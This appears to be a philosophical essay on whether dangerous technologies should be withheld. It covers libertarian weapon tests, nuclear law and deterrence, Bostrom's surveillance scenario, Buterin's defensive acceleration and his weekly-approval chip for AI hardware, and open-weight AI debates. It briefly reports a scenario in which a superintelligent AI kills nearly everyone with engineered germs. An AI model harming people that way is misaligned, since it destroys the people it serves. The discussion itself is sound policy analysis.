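Jonas objected to certain gambles because of what humanity could lose. Others condemn certain weapons for what an owner could do with them, and argue that nobody should have a weapon with no legitimate use, however careful the owner is and however unlikely a disaster may be. On this view, a collector who kept a nuclear bomb in a vault for fifty years and never armed it would still have done wrong.

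This view has an advantage over arguments from risk because it avoids the unfairness of banning something useful that some people would have used well. If every use of a weapon would be wrong, a ban doesn't stop its owner from doing anything they had a right to do. Supporters have to show that the weapon has no legitimate use, and that this makes it wrong to own as well as to use.

### The Blocks' test

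Walter Block and Matthew Block (2000), in *Toward a Universal Libertarian Theory of Gun (Weapon) Control*, argue for a ban on nuclear bombs but defend private gun ownership. As libertarians, they think the law should forbid only the use or threat of force against people or their justly acquired property. Someone who waves a pistol at a neighbour threatens force, but someone who keeps it in a drawer or a holster doesn't. The Blocks accept that guns are dangerous, but argue that a government that banned things for being dangerous would also have to ban cars, scissors and boxers' arms.

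The Blocks' test is whether an owner could use a weapon purely in defence and confine the damage to the aggressors. An opponent can ask whether a right to own pistols also covers rifles, bazookas, tanks, battleships and finally nuclear bombs. The Blocks draw the line at nuclear bombs, because a person can fire a bazooka at an attacker and hit nobody else, but the blast and fallout from a nuclear bomb in a city will reach innocent people too.

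The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard had already called this "a crucial difference in kind", but he also counted conventional aerial bombs among the forbidden weapons. The Blocks are more permissive and require only that someone could aim the weapon in principle, since even pistols and knives sometimes miss. Their test would rule out a missile that lands at random but could allow one that is merely inaccurate.

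The Blocks therefore judge a weapon by the best use anyone could make of it. For Bostrom and Sotos, a technology's danger depends on how many holders would misuse it, but that number doesn't affect the Blocks' judgment. They would accept pistol ownership even if thousands of owners committed murder, and would still object to a bomb whose only owner was a thoroughly good person. The Blocks say they are not concerned with whether gun control saves lives.

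### Population density and asteroids

The Blocks propose that people in more crowded places may own only less powerful weapons, because it is harder for an owner there to confine the damage. If 1,000 people lived evenly spaced on Jupiter, each would have about 60 million square kilometres, more than the area of Asia, and could keep an atom bomb in the basement. In the Sahara, fallout would still reach a few innocent people, so the Blocks might allow a large stock of TNT there but not an ordinary atom bomb. On a planet as crowded as a full phone box, they would ban pistols and perhaps knives.

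The Blocks suggest that if a weapon's power and population density could be measured on a common scale, their product would be the same everywhere along the line between legal and illegal weapons. A place ten times as crowded would then allow a tenth of the power. They don't claim that anyone can really measure this, and the idea fits badly with their original test, which rules out any weapon that must harm even one bystander. If a weapon's power is the area it devastates, then power multiplied by density is the number of people in that area, so a fixed limit would let a weapon endanger some number of bystanders.

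A harder problem is that nuclear bombs might have a good use away from the Earth. Someone could blow up an approaching asteroid, as in the film *Armageddon*, without hurting any innocent person. The Blocks address even this science-fiction case because they want their principles to hold in every possible universe. They answer that anyone who owns a bomb for this purpose must also have a rocket to launch it. Rockets cost billions of dollars, so few people would keep bombs at home.

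This answer is weak because it would let a billionaire with a rocket keep a hydrogen bomb in a city, and the same rocket could carry the bomb to another city. The Blocks also admit that the problem could return if rockets became cheap. If one imaginable good use makes a weapon legitimate, almost any weapon is legitimate. The test works better if it counts only uses that people could realistically need, but then its result depends on facts that may change.

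The Blocks also concede that they can't say exactly when somebody has a bomb. A determined criminal could easily bring the trigger and the rest of the device together from a mile apart, while a sneeze might set off the explosion if they are a millimetre apart. A law against every arrangement that somebody could turn into a bomb would forbid stocks of copper and zinc, which they call absurd. They find no real solution, because distance is a continuum, and fall back on context and the judgement of a "reasonable man". That may be good enough for a court, but it leaves largely unclear whether someone has a weapon if they own a dangerous virus's genetic sequence and a DNA synthesis machine but haven't yet put the two together.

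### From wrongful use to wrongful ownership

Other libertarians argue that even if using a weapon would be wrong, it doesn't follow that owning it is. In *Property Rights and Gun Control*, Fegley and Dominiak (2021) argue that only acts can violate rights, and that possession is a state of affairs, not an act. Acquiring a bomb is an act, but a person can do it in secret, and a threat has to be communicated to someone. They also argue that buying a bomb is not an attack that others may repel in self-defence. They compare the buyer to a violent husband who is asleep. He may well beat his wife again, but while he sleeps there is no attack for her to resist.

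They also object to the Blocks' answer to an art lover who wants a live hydrogen bomb in his basement purely to contemplate it. The Blocks offer him the empty casing. If he insists on a working bomb, the Blocks reply that if personal perceptions count at all, the law should go by those of his frightened neighbours. They compare the neighbours to a man who shoots an actor running at him with a rubber knife, and say the man acted in self-defence because he reasonably thought he was about to die.

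Fegley and Dominiak answer that the actor did nothing to forfeit his rights, so shooting him violates those rights even if the mistake is understandable. They argue that if fear were enough to justify a ban, a neighbour terrified of semi-automatic rifles could have those banned too. They add that firing a rifle without hitting a bystander takes far more skill than leaving a bomb alone.

The objection about fear succeeds against what the Blocks say about neighbours, but not against their main test, which is whether a weapon's damage can be confined. For a rifle, that depends on physics, not on how frightened a neighbour is. The objection about possession is more serious. The Blocks have shown, at most, that every explosion in a populated place would be wrong, but someone could possess a bomb that never explodes and so kills nobody.

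Duff and Marshall's Harm Prevention Principle could close the gap. A government could forbid people to own the bomb because a ban is the surest way to prevent explosions, and the ban would be a light burden if the bomb had no legitimate use. But this justifies the ban by its results, which the Blocks wanted to avoid. Fegley and Dominiak would instead let property owners agree among themselves which weapons to allow, much as a nightclub sets rules at the door. That could work for rifles, but a bomb's owner would need the agreement of everyone in range of the fallout, and one refusal among millions would rule it out.

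### Weapons that the law condemns

Governments have long condemned some kinds of weapons. The International Court of Justice, in *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), describes two main principles of humanitarian law, the body of law on how armies may fight. The first protects civilians by forbidding states ever to use weapons that can't distinguish between civilian and military targets. This is close to the Blocks' test. The second protects soldiers from unnecessary suffering, meaning more harm than a legitimate military aim requires. The Blocks' test has no equivalent because it protects only bystanders.

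These principles have led states to ban some weapons that could never threaten civilization, including small explosive bullets and dum-dum bullets, which expand inside the body. An ordinary bullet already puts a soldier out of action, and these only make the wound worse. A 1995 protocol on blinding lasers follows similar reasoning. It forbids states to use or transfer lasers designed to blind people permanently. It doesn't cover lasers that blind people incidentally during a legitimate task, such as measuring the distance to a target. A blinding laser might kill nobody, so the objection to it can't be that it could cause mass death.

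The Court adds that a weapon unlawful in itself does not become lawful because a state uses it for a legitimate purpose. A country defending itself against invasion still may not use poison gas. The law is stricter here than an expected-harm calculation, which would allow the gas if it saved enough lives.

Most of these rules concern use, so a state can obey them while keeping a full arsenal. A 1925 treaty had already banned germ warfare, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile the weapons. Some states have violated it, but it makes no exception for responsible owners. It covers only kinds and quantities of germs that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A laboratory may therefore keep a little anthrax to test a vaccine.

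### What the Court left undecided

No treaty of this kind covered nuclear weapons in the 1990s. According to the Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory Opinion of the International Court of Justice on Nuclear Weapons* (2026), a campaign by lawyers, physicians and peace groups led the United Nations General Assembly to ask the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The Court's answer was advisory, so it did not bind states as a judgment would.

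The judges found no specific permission for nuclear weapons and, by eleven votes to three, no comprehensive ban. They then applied the general principles, observing that the destructive power of nuclear weapons "cannot be contained in either space or time", which suggests that the weapons must fail any test of discrimination. But Britain defended the weapons with the same point about population density that the Blocks make, arguing that a small bomb dropped on warships at sea, or on troops in a sparsely populated area, might kill comparatively few civilians.

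Other states replied that nuclear weapons could never be used in a way that distinguished soldiers from civilians. The Court did not fully accept either argument. It noted that no state defending limited strikes had specified when they would be justified, or shown that they would not escalate into a larger war. It thought the use of nuclear weapons was "scarcely reconcilable" with humanitarian law, but did not have enough information to conclude that every use would be illegal.

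The court's central finding was that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would generally be illegal, but that it couldn't say whether this was so in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. The judges split seven to seven, and the President's casting vote decided it. Three of the seven opponents had also voted against the finding that there was no comprehensive ban, so not all seven thought the central finding too strict.

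Some states argued that having nuclear weapons is itself an unlawful threat. The Court replied that a threat of force is illegal if carrying it out would be illegal, so the answer depends on what the owner is prepared to do with the weapons. Since the judges couldn't rule out every use, they couldn't find that possession is always illegal. They also declined to take a position on the policy of deterrence.

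In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids the countries that join it to make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. Its preamble declares that any use of them would violate humanitarian law. The treaty is a clear example of condemning an entire kind of weapon. The nine states that have nuclear weapons stayed out of the negotiations and have not joined, so the treaty doesn't bind them.

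### Having the bomb and using it

At a Vatican conference in 2017, Pope Francis also firmly condemned both the threat of using nuclear weapons and "their very possession". Pope John Paul II had accepted deterrence in 1982 as a temporary step towards disarmament. Francis mentioned the risk of an accidental explosion, which is an argument from expected harm. But he also said that the weapons serve a mentality of fear that affects the whole human race, and this would be true even if no bomb ever went off.

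The German philosopher Günther Anders had reached a similar conclusion in the 1950s. In *Reflections on the H Bomb*, he argued that no goal could come close to matching the size of the bomb as a means. He developed the point in *Commandments in the Atomic Age*, first published in 1957. Anders reasoned that a means serves some end, but a nuclear war would destroy every end along with the world in which people pursue them. The bomb therefore can't be a means, and calling it a weapon makes it sound like just another weapon.

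This argument applies to a war that would destroy everything. It applies less well to a single bomb, since the United States dropped two on Japan in pursuit of a goal that was still achievable after the explosions. It also would not apply to Britain's example of the warships.

Anders also rejected the claim that states make the bomb only in order not to use it. He wrote that nothing has ever been made for that purpose, though sometimes a threat has been enough. He thought nuclear weapons had changed politics so thoroughly that most political acts now took place within a situation the weapons had created. This implies that having the bomb is already a way of using it. In the same way, a robber who points a gun and collects the money has used the gun, even if he never fires.

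The comparison fits a known arsenal much better than a secret one. A bomb that nobody else knows about frightens and influences no one, as Fegley and Dominiak would point out. But a state that relies on deterrence has to let others know that it might fire, so in the Blocks' terms its weapons are closer to a pistol in the hand than to one in a drawer.

Anders took no comfort in the bomb having responsible owners. In *Über die Bombe und die Wurzeln unserer Apokalypse-Blindheit* ("On the Bomb and the Roots of Our Blindness to the Apocalypse," 1956), he quotes a journalist who was thankful that the bomb was not in the hands of nihilists. Anders compares this to being thankful that dirt is not in dirty hands, when the dirt makes even clean hands dirty. He grants that it may matter who holds the bomb if the holder uses it. But even if nobody uses it today, it will still threaten the next generation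 and the one after.

He also creates a difficulty for his own position. He writes that even if states destroyed every bomb, people would still "have" the bomb, because they would know how to make it and nobody can destroy that knowledge. He concludes that the goal must be never to use it. But if people can't avoid having the bomb in this sense, having it can hardly be wrong. His objection has to be to keeping finished bombs ready to fire, which states can stop doing.

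### The deterrence reply

Defenders of nuclear deterrence also start from the fact that nobody can uninvent the bomb. *Ethics and the Possession of Nuclear Weapons* explains that, because of this, the bomb's main role has become to stop other states from using theirs. If the most scrupulous states disarmed, a state that cheated could threaten them without fear of retaliation. A government may therefore keep the bomb because it thinks a nuclear attack would be terrible. If possession prevents use, the bomb has a legitimate purpose, which the Blocks miss because they consider only what happens when someone detonates it.

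Deterrence is a strong reply to anyone who claims that possession can do no good, but critics can still object to what it requires. The Court observed that deterrence works only if the intention to use the weapons is credible. A government must therefore be ready, or pretend to be ready, to do something that may be a mass killing of innocent people. The pretence would be hard to keep up for decades, because the crews who operate the missiles have to believe their orders are real. No state told the Court that it could lawfully threaten an unlawful act.

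Whether deterrence works is also uncertain. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but governments disagree about why, and an accident could still start a war. Deterrence might also make war rarer but kill more people on average. Suppose that without deterrence there were a 2 per cent chance each year of a small nuclear war that killed a million people, and that with it there were a 0.5 per cent chance of a large one that killed 100 million. War would be a quarter as likely, but expected deaths would rise from 20,000 a year to 500,000.

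The reply also justifies possession only by governments that have a known enemy with something to lose. A private owner has no such enemy to deter, and the threat of retaliation would not deter the people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. Nor does the reply justify publishing the recipe for a plague, since that would arm attackers along with everyone else.

### Laboratories and power stations

Condemning technologies by kind rules out fewer of them than it may seem to. Block and Block allow nuclear power stations and laboratories that keep viruses, because neither is a weapon, even though nobody could confine the damage from an explosion or an escaped virus to guilty people. They argue that a law against everything that could hurt bystanders in the worst case would have to ban all aircraft, and even baseball stadiums without roofs, since a ball might break a window.

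By their test, therefore, an object is wrong to possess if it is a weapon and its owner cannot confine the harm it does. Great potential harm alone is not enough. A laboratory on Earth may keep a virus that could kill millions, but no one on the overcrowded planet may keep a pistol. The Biological Weapons Convention similarly depends on purpose, since it allows a vaccine laboratory to keep the anthrax it needs.

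This is sensible, because power stations and laboratories do a lot of good. But an object's purpose can change with its owner. The Blocks wrote in 2000 that nobody could regard aeroplanes as weapons, apart from those flown by kamikaze pilots in the Second World War. The following year, hijackers flew airliners into the World Trade Center. Similarly, a virus sample is just as deadly after a thief takes it from the laboratory. Sandberg left intention out of his criteria because including it would excuse designers who meant well, and here it would also excuse careless laboratories.

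The DNA synthesis machine easily passes the Blocks' test, so anyone who wants to keep it from the public has to argue from the number of likely buyers, the chance of misuse or the lack of safeguards. Condemning a whole kind of thing is more useful when it serves only to kill, as with detailed plans for spreading a plague through a city. A publisher could refuse to print such plans without first estimating how many readers would carry them out.

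## The view that restriction is the greater danger

Some people agree that a few capabilities could be catastrophic but still oppose withholding them, because they fear the power needed to enforce the restriction more than the capabilities. A publisher who turns down plans for spreading a plague takes very little from anyone, but stopping every other publisher, and anyone who might work out a similar plan alone, would take far more power than a publisher has. Opponents of withholding also argue that it leaves a capability with the governments and companies best placed to abuse it, and that defences develop faster when many people can work on them.

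### Surveillance of everyone

If anyone could make the easy bomb at home, punishment would not deter every attacker, so the police would have to catch people while they were still preparing. Bostrom describes what this might require in a scenario he calls the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones covering all directions. Software interprets the recordings in real time and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer through the tag or dispatch a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only in places that already have enough sensors. To protect privacy, the software blurs intimate body parts, and separate human and automated checks monitor the officers.

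Bostrom calculates that governments could monitor everyone in the world for less than 1 per cent of global GDP if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year. For eight billion people, that would be about $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks the system might pay for itself by preventing ordinary crimes.

Even a very accurate system would flag mostly innocent people, because attackers are so rare. Suppose that one person in a million is planning to destroy a city, and that the system detects all 8,000 of them but also flags one innocent person in 10,000. It would flag about 800,000 innocent people, a hundred for every plotter. Bostrom expects that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support locking people up at that ratio.

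The surveillance would also have to cover every country. If a single release of a germ could kill billions, one state that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone else, even if it refused because its constitution protected privacy. Governments might also have to build the system before anybody made the dangerous discovery. Bostrom thinks the system would take many years to build, while the warning could be as short as a few hours.

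Bostrom concedes that such a system could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views. People who knew that everything they did was recorded might become timid and conventional. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, there might be no other country left to show that people could live differently. Leaving the system switched off until an emergency would not remove these dangers, because it would still give any future tyrant the tools for what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". If there were a 1 per cent chance each year of a tyrant taking control, the chance over fifty years would be about 39 per cent.

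Bostrom argues that the possibility of a black ball is a reason in favour of the panopticon, but he does not claim that it outweighs the reasons against. He also suggests safeguards, such as requiring several independent bodies to agree before the system can operate. But his opponents can accept nearly everything he says about what enforcement would require and treat it as an argument against enforcement.

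Nielsen is more torn. For most of his life he believed that people should pursue science aggressively and ban only obviously harmful applications, but the vulnerable world hypothesis has made him doubt that this approach can work for ever. He is still extremely reluctant to accept "Big Brother", and suspects there are other solutions. He asks whether anyone could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would suppress catastrophic risks while leaving people at least as free as they are now. By "provably" he means with very strong guarantees, since nobody can prove mathematically how officials will behave. He is encouraged that past surveillance systems had little outside oversight and served the regimes that ran them, because this suggests that designers have hardly tried to do better.

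Nielsen is also surprised by how little harm Apple seems to have done, given that it knows far more about him than the East German secret police knew about most citizens. But this is weak evidence for the panopticon because, as he points out, Apple has no power of life and death over him, whereas the freedom officers could have people arrested.

### Controls that leave most people alone

One reply is that most restrictions require far less surveillance than a freedom tag. General surveillance is necessary only if the method is widely known and the materials are widely available. A bomb that needs plutonium can be controlled by tracking the plutonium, and monitored DNA synthesis providers can check orders without looking into anyone's home. Bostrom himself would start with such measures, including tighter checks on customers of biotechnology suppliers and on the staff of some laboratories.

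This reply greatly weakens the surveillance objection, which is strongest against attempts to control something like the easy bomb. But Bostrom warns that narrow measures protect against only some dangers, and perhaps only for a while. If DNA synthesis machines became small and cheap enough to build at home, inspectors would have to find machines in garages instead of visiting a few companies. Anyone who defends narrow controls today should therefore say what they would do if the controls stopped working.

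Narrow controls can also restrict the wrong people. Uranium enriched with lasers could be used in power stations or in bombs. If an international body banned the method, companies that wanted to build power stations would probably comply, but governments that wanted bombs might carry on in secret.

### Governments as the likelier destroyers

Some critics argue that the panopticon would make catastrophe more likely, and so should be rejected even if survival is all that matters. Governments have killed far more people than any private terrorist has, many of them their own citizens. A world government would have to stay in power to keep preventing disasters, so it would have reason to crush its opponents, suppress inventions that might strengthen them, and seek terrible weapons for its own use. Bostrom mentions that a global institution might keep a nuclear arsenal in case anyone tried to break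 away.

A government with the power to prevent a disaster may not use it well. Many states could stop subsidising fossil fuels but keep the subsidies because they benefit politically influential groups. A world government might have the same weakness, and it would have no rival to expose its failures.

These are good reasons to fear a world government, but the historical comparison is less convincing than it looks. Governments have killed more people than terrorists partly because only governments had armies. The record can't show how many people terrorists would kill with a germ capable of killing billions. The argument also has little bearing on more limited powers, such as licensing laboratories. A state may license them badly or corruptly, but that power doesn't give it the means to rule the world.

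### Leaving the capability with a few

Even without general surveillance, withholding a capability from the public usually leaves somebody else holding it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, reported some informal online polls in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He asked people to imagine a technology too dangerous for everyone to use freely, and to choose between giving somebody a monopoly on it and delaying it by ten years. On three platforms, and with three different candidates for the monopoly, large majorities chose the delay.

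The respondents were hardly a representative sample, but most of them preferred a ten-year delay, itself a severe restriction, to a monopoly. Their answers distinguish the objection to delay from the objection to monopoly, which people often conflate. Buterin himself thinks delay would also be very harmful. Life expectancy rose so much over the last century that the gains far exceed the losses from both world wars, and postponing such gains by a decade would lead to many deaths.

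Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, argues that central authorities are often the source of the risk. He notes that government-funded experiments on making viruses more dangerous may have caused the Covid pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the disease spread through the air. He thinks armed forces are the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe, and that governments would probably exempt them from safety rules.

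Companies have made a similar argument about open-weight models. In a July 2026 letter quoted by Willison (2026), 235 firms warned that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure" and weakens competition. Many signatories, such as the chipmaker Nvidia, have a commercial interest in the matter. Scott Alexander, a blogger with no such stake, suggests in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that open models could make the difference between "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs". But he adds that they also remove any chance of keeping criminals from using them.

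In another essay, Alexander wants to keep open a strategy he calls "plan C", in which AI companies that care about safety would build the most dangerous systems first, use their lead to make them safer, and release them just before less careful rivals caught up. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that people with cruder motives make functionally the same plan, since they also believe they are the good guys. He borrows Alexander's own earlier distinction between logical debate, an asymmetric weapon that works better for people who are right, and violence, which works equally well for anybody. Racing for a decisive lead resembles violence in that it rewards whoever is ahead, and it gives outsiders no way to check that the winner deserves their trust.

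### Watching the few

Those who favour withholding can answer that a few holders are much easier to watch than millions, since inspectors could visit ten laboratories every month. Fewer holders can also mean fewer misuses, even if each one is more likely to misuse the technology. If ten laboratories had a dangerous capability and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of misusing it in a given year, the chance that any of them did so would be about 1 per cent. If ten million people had it and each was a thousand times less likely to misuse it than a laboratory, there would still be about ten misuses a year.

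But this calculation treats every misuse as equally bad, and a monopolist can do things that one holder among millions can't. A government that alone had a decisive weapon could use it to rule everyone else, perhaps for a very long time. Inspection also helps only if somebody can act on the findings, and a court that could close a laboratory would struggle to close down the army.

Dividing control may therefore matter more than reducing the number of holders. Buterin proposes putting a chip in each industrial AI machine that would let it keep running only if three major international bodies all signed an approval every week. At least one of the three would have no military ties. The approval would cover every machine at once, so nobody could switch off only a rival's. In an emergency, the bodies could cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two, without putting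 surveillance chips in people's laptops.

A weakness of the scheme is that any one of the three bodies could stop everyone's machines by refusing to sign. But it is a strong restriction that involves neither general surveillance nor a monopoly, and its designer opposes concentrated power.

### Defensive acceleration

Buterin offers it only as a fallback, in case liability rules prove too weak. His main proposal is defensive acceleration, or "d/acc", which means speeding up technologies that protect people without putting anyone in charge of them. Bostrom's similar idea, differential technological development, is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Buterin puts more emphasis on speeding up the protective ones and on avoiding central control of them.

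He thinks safety and freedom depend on each other. Where attack is easy, frightened people look for a protector, who may then stay in power permanently. Small communities can look after themselves in places that are easy to defend, such as mountainous Switzerland.

*My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) compares building defences to putting armour on the sheep instead of hunting down all the wolves. It responds to a scenario in which a superintelligent AI kills nearly everyone with engineered germs. Buterin suggests that better ventilation and air cleaning could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four, immediate testing by a factor of three, and stronger immune systems by a factor of 1.5. Together, these measures could cut the spread by a factor of 18. If each patient would otherwise infect 15 people, each would now infect fewer than one, and the outbreak would die out.

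These figures are rough guesses, and they can be multiplied together only if the measures work independently and most people adopt them. The measures are attractive because they would work against any airborne germ, whoever released it, so nobody would have to watch everyone to identify the attacker in advance.

In this argument, wide access matters most in software. If only attackers have an AI system that is very good at finding flaws, they will find many, but if programmers have it too, they can find the flaws before releasing the program. Buterin concludes that defence is hopeless mainly if one party gets very far ahead, so withholding a capability from everyone else could create the danger it was meant to prevent. He accepts that slowing down superintelligent AI would still be good, and calls his arguments speculative.

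### Resilience and nonproliferation

Sayash Kapoor, who worked on the marginal risk framework, and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan make a related case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They contrast nonproliferation, which tries to stop a capability from spreading, with resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it.

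Nonproliferation has been at least partly enforceable for nuclear weapons because enriched uranium is hard to get. Kapoor and Narayanan see no comparable bottleneck for AI. The main techniques are public, and Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Governments that wanted a longer delay would have to keep adding controls, perhaps by licensing each model and deciding what researchers could publish. The next powerful technology would lead to similar demands. A society that relied on a single barrier would be very vulnerable if somebody found a much cheaper way to train models.

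People who hold this view don't rule out strong measures, but they want a stronger justification for a restriction the more it rests on harms that haven't happened yet, burdens people who wouldn't cause those harms, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process.

Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence comes from software security. For years, anyone has been able to download programs that automatically test software and find flaws on a scale no human could match. These programs became mainly tools of defence, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to extend this kind of testing to schools, hospitals and power grids, and to pay experts who report flaws. They also recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials to protect against biological attacks.

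The last two measures restrict access and are very close to the narrow controls that Bostrom suggests, so the two camps disagree less about biology than their slogans imply. Both camps would stop an attacker from buying certain things, but they differ over whether to restrict an AI model that could tell the attacker what to buy.

Narayanan and Kapoor first made the case for resilience in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) on the basis that AI is an ordinary technology, but the case doesn't depend on that premise. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* rejects the premise and still largely accepts their advice, arguing that slowing AI would also slow the defences against its hostile users.

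### When defences come too late

Defence may still lag behind attack for years. The security expert Bruce Schneier describes a deluge of software flaws that AI models are finding and exploiting, and expects adaptation to be hard (Schneier (2026), in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*). Finding a flaw doesn't protect a hospital until someone installs the fix. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that teenagers could for a time bring down major websites in the early days of the internet, and that restricting the most advanced AI might help in the short run. Vaccines and ventilation take longer to deploy than software, and an attacker may need to succeed only once.

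A head start for careful holders is valuable during such a gap. While discussing recent advances in cryptography, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly warned in *AI #197* that some new AI capabilities could have terrifying consequences, especially if American companies with closed models did not have a large lead.

Whether to accept the gap before defences are ready depends on how much wide access shortens it. Suppose the yearly risk of catastrophe during the gap is 2 per cent with wide access and 0.5 per cent with restriction. If defences take two years with wide access and five years with restriction, the total risk is about 4 per cent with wide access and 2.5 per cent with restriction. Because wide access makes each year four times as dangerous, it is safer only if it gets defences ready in less than about a quarter of the time that restriction would take.

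Access alone may not achieve that. Nielsen points out that safety is largely a public good, which markets undersupply because the people who pay for it can't charge everyone who benefits. A million people could have a model that is good at designing vaccines without any of them paying for a factory to make the doses. Resilience requires many public bodies to work well together, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the United States government has a poor record of this.

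### What each side would have to show

Someone who wants to withhold a capability would have to identify a step that officials can control, such as the sale of a material, and show that controlling it will delay attackers long enough to matter. They should also say who will keep the capability and who can take it away from those keepers. Kapoor and Narayanan also reasonably ask supporters of strong intervention to say in advance where they would stop. Would they forbid open-weight models, for example, or restrict where AI researchers may travel?

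Opponents of restriction would have to show that the particular restriction proposed is more dangerous than the capability it would restrict. Warning about a world police state is not enough if the proposal is to check orders for synthetic DNA. If they argue that defences will protect people, they need evidence that those defences will be in place before attackers are ready, which is a much stronger claim than saying that someone will invent them.

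Their position is weakest for a weapon that is easy to make and impossible to defend against. Wide access can't help there, and narrow controls may not work. Opponents of restriction would have to argue that universal surveillance is worse than the attacks it would prevent, or that it would fail to prevent them. The first claim is plausible if the attacks would destroy a few cities and the surveillance would lead to permanent tyranny, but much less plausible if a single attack could kill everyone.

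## Whether danger has a threshold or only degrees

People who believe in a moral threshold think that an attack that could kill everyone falls under a different principle from one that would destroy a few cities. People who weigh expected harm think the two differ only in degree. Real technologies differ in too many ways to settle the disagreement, so an artificial comparison helps.

Two hypothetical technologies have equal benefits. Technology A kills 10,000 people every year. Technology B has a one-in-800,000 chance each year of killing all eight billion people, and otherwise kills nobody. Eight billion divided by 800,000 is 10,000, so the expected deaths are equal. Over a century, A will kill a million people, while B has about a one-in-8,000 chance of killing anyone.

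Someone who counts only expected deaths has no reason to prefer A to B, or B to A. Jonas would forbid B however useful it was, but his ban would not apply to A, which does not threaten humanity's existence. Most societies already accept something like A in road traffic, which kills about 120 times as many people by the figures Sandberg cites.

### What could make B worse

The most obvious difference is that B could prevent all future generations from being born. If humanity would otherwise have 800 billion descendants, B's expected loss is about a million lives a year, a hundred times A's. Expected-harm reasoning can easily include these descendants, although philosophers disagree about whether it is a loss if they are never born.

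Counting future people also creates a sudden jump in the amount of harm. A disaster that killed 99 per cent of humanity would leave 80 million people, who might rebuild. Killing them too would end another 80 million lives and prevent the births of all 800 billion descendants, so the last 1 per cent of deaths would do far more harm than the first 99 per cent. This jump in harm need not be a moral threshold, because the same principle can apply on both sides of it.

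Irreversibility matters because people can learn from A's accidents. If they reduced its death toll by 5 per cent each year, it would kill about 200,000 people in total instead of 10,000 a year for ever. B's first accident would leave nobody to learn from it. An expected-harm calculation also accounts for this difference if it covers a long enough period.

B's deaths would also all happen together. Large disasters cause further deaths by destroying hospitals and farms, and a calculation of expected deaths can include those. But even without further effects, some people would prefer a certain loss of 10,000 lives to a tiny chance of losing everyone. Expected deaths alone can't account for that preference. One could give large disasters extra weight, so that doubling the deaths more than doubles the badness, but this weight could grow smoothly without a threshold.

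Consent is less useful for distinguishing the two technologies. If A's victims are random, each person has a one-in-800,000 chance of dying each year under either technology, and nobody has agreed to either risk. Consent makes A more acceptable than B only if most of A's victims chose to use it. Expected-harm reasoning accounts poorly for consent, as Hansson's repairman example showed, but that objection applies to small imposed risks as well as enormous ones.

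The probabilities may also be unreliable. Officials can count A's victims, but B's one in 800,000 has to come from a theory, which may have hidden flaws. Bostrom gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954. The scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, because they assumed only one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would contribute to the reaction. The other kind contributed even more, and the yield was 15 megatons.

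Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the analysis of B contains a similar mistake, and that B's true yearly risk would then be one in 1,000. This makes the overall yearly risk about one in 89,000 and raises the expected deaths from 10,000 a year to about 90,000. Expected-harm reasoning can allow for unreliable estimates in this way if someone can roughly estimate the chance of a mistake. If nobody can, a rule such as Gardiner's may be more useful, but the reason for caution would then be that the chance is unknown, rather than that the possible death toll has reached a particular size.

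### Constraints that give way

Philosophers have studied moral thresholds most closely in cases of killing and torture. Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong because of the kind of act they are, even when they would produce a better result. Immanuel Kant took this to an extreme when he wrote that it would be better for a whole people to perish than for injustice to be done.

Threshold deontology is less strict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics*, this theory's constraints hold until obeying them would have dire enough consequences, after which the consequences determine what is right. An official may not torture an innocent person to save two lives, but may do so to save a thousand if the threshold lies between those numbers. The simple version applies one threshold to every kind of wrong, while the sliding version sets higher thresholds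 for more serious wrongs, so stepping on a snail takes less to justify than stepping on a baby.

Threshold deontology is almost the reverse of Jonas's view. Jonas lets people weigh harms against benefits in ordinary matters but not when humanity is at stake, while a threshold deontologist follows fixed constraints in ordinary matters and starts weighing when the stakes become extreme. Threshold deontology therefore doesn't support a ban on every gamble with human survival.

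Threshold deontology helps explain why fairness to careful users seems to matter more for some technologies than for others. Suppose careful users have a right not to lose a useful tool because of what strangers might do with it. A threshold deontologist could respect that right for kitchen knives, even if a ban would save a few lives on balance, and override it for a bomb that is easy to make.

### Alexander's objection

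Both views need a cut-off. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander argued in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000) that any cut-off would be arbitrary. If officials may torture an innocent person to save 1,000 lives, it is hard to say why the number shouldn't be 900 or 2,000.

He also argued that cut-offs lead to strange results in cases close to them. Cook (2017) quotes several of these cases in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology* and tries to answer them. In one, the threshold for torture is 100 lives, and a terrorist has hidden exactly 100 hostages with bombs. The police torture his innocent mother until he reveals where one hostage is. Only 99 are now in danger, so it seems the police have to stop. Cook replies that they may continue, because saving all 100 justifies the torture from start to finish.

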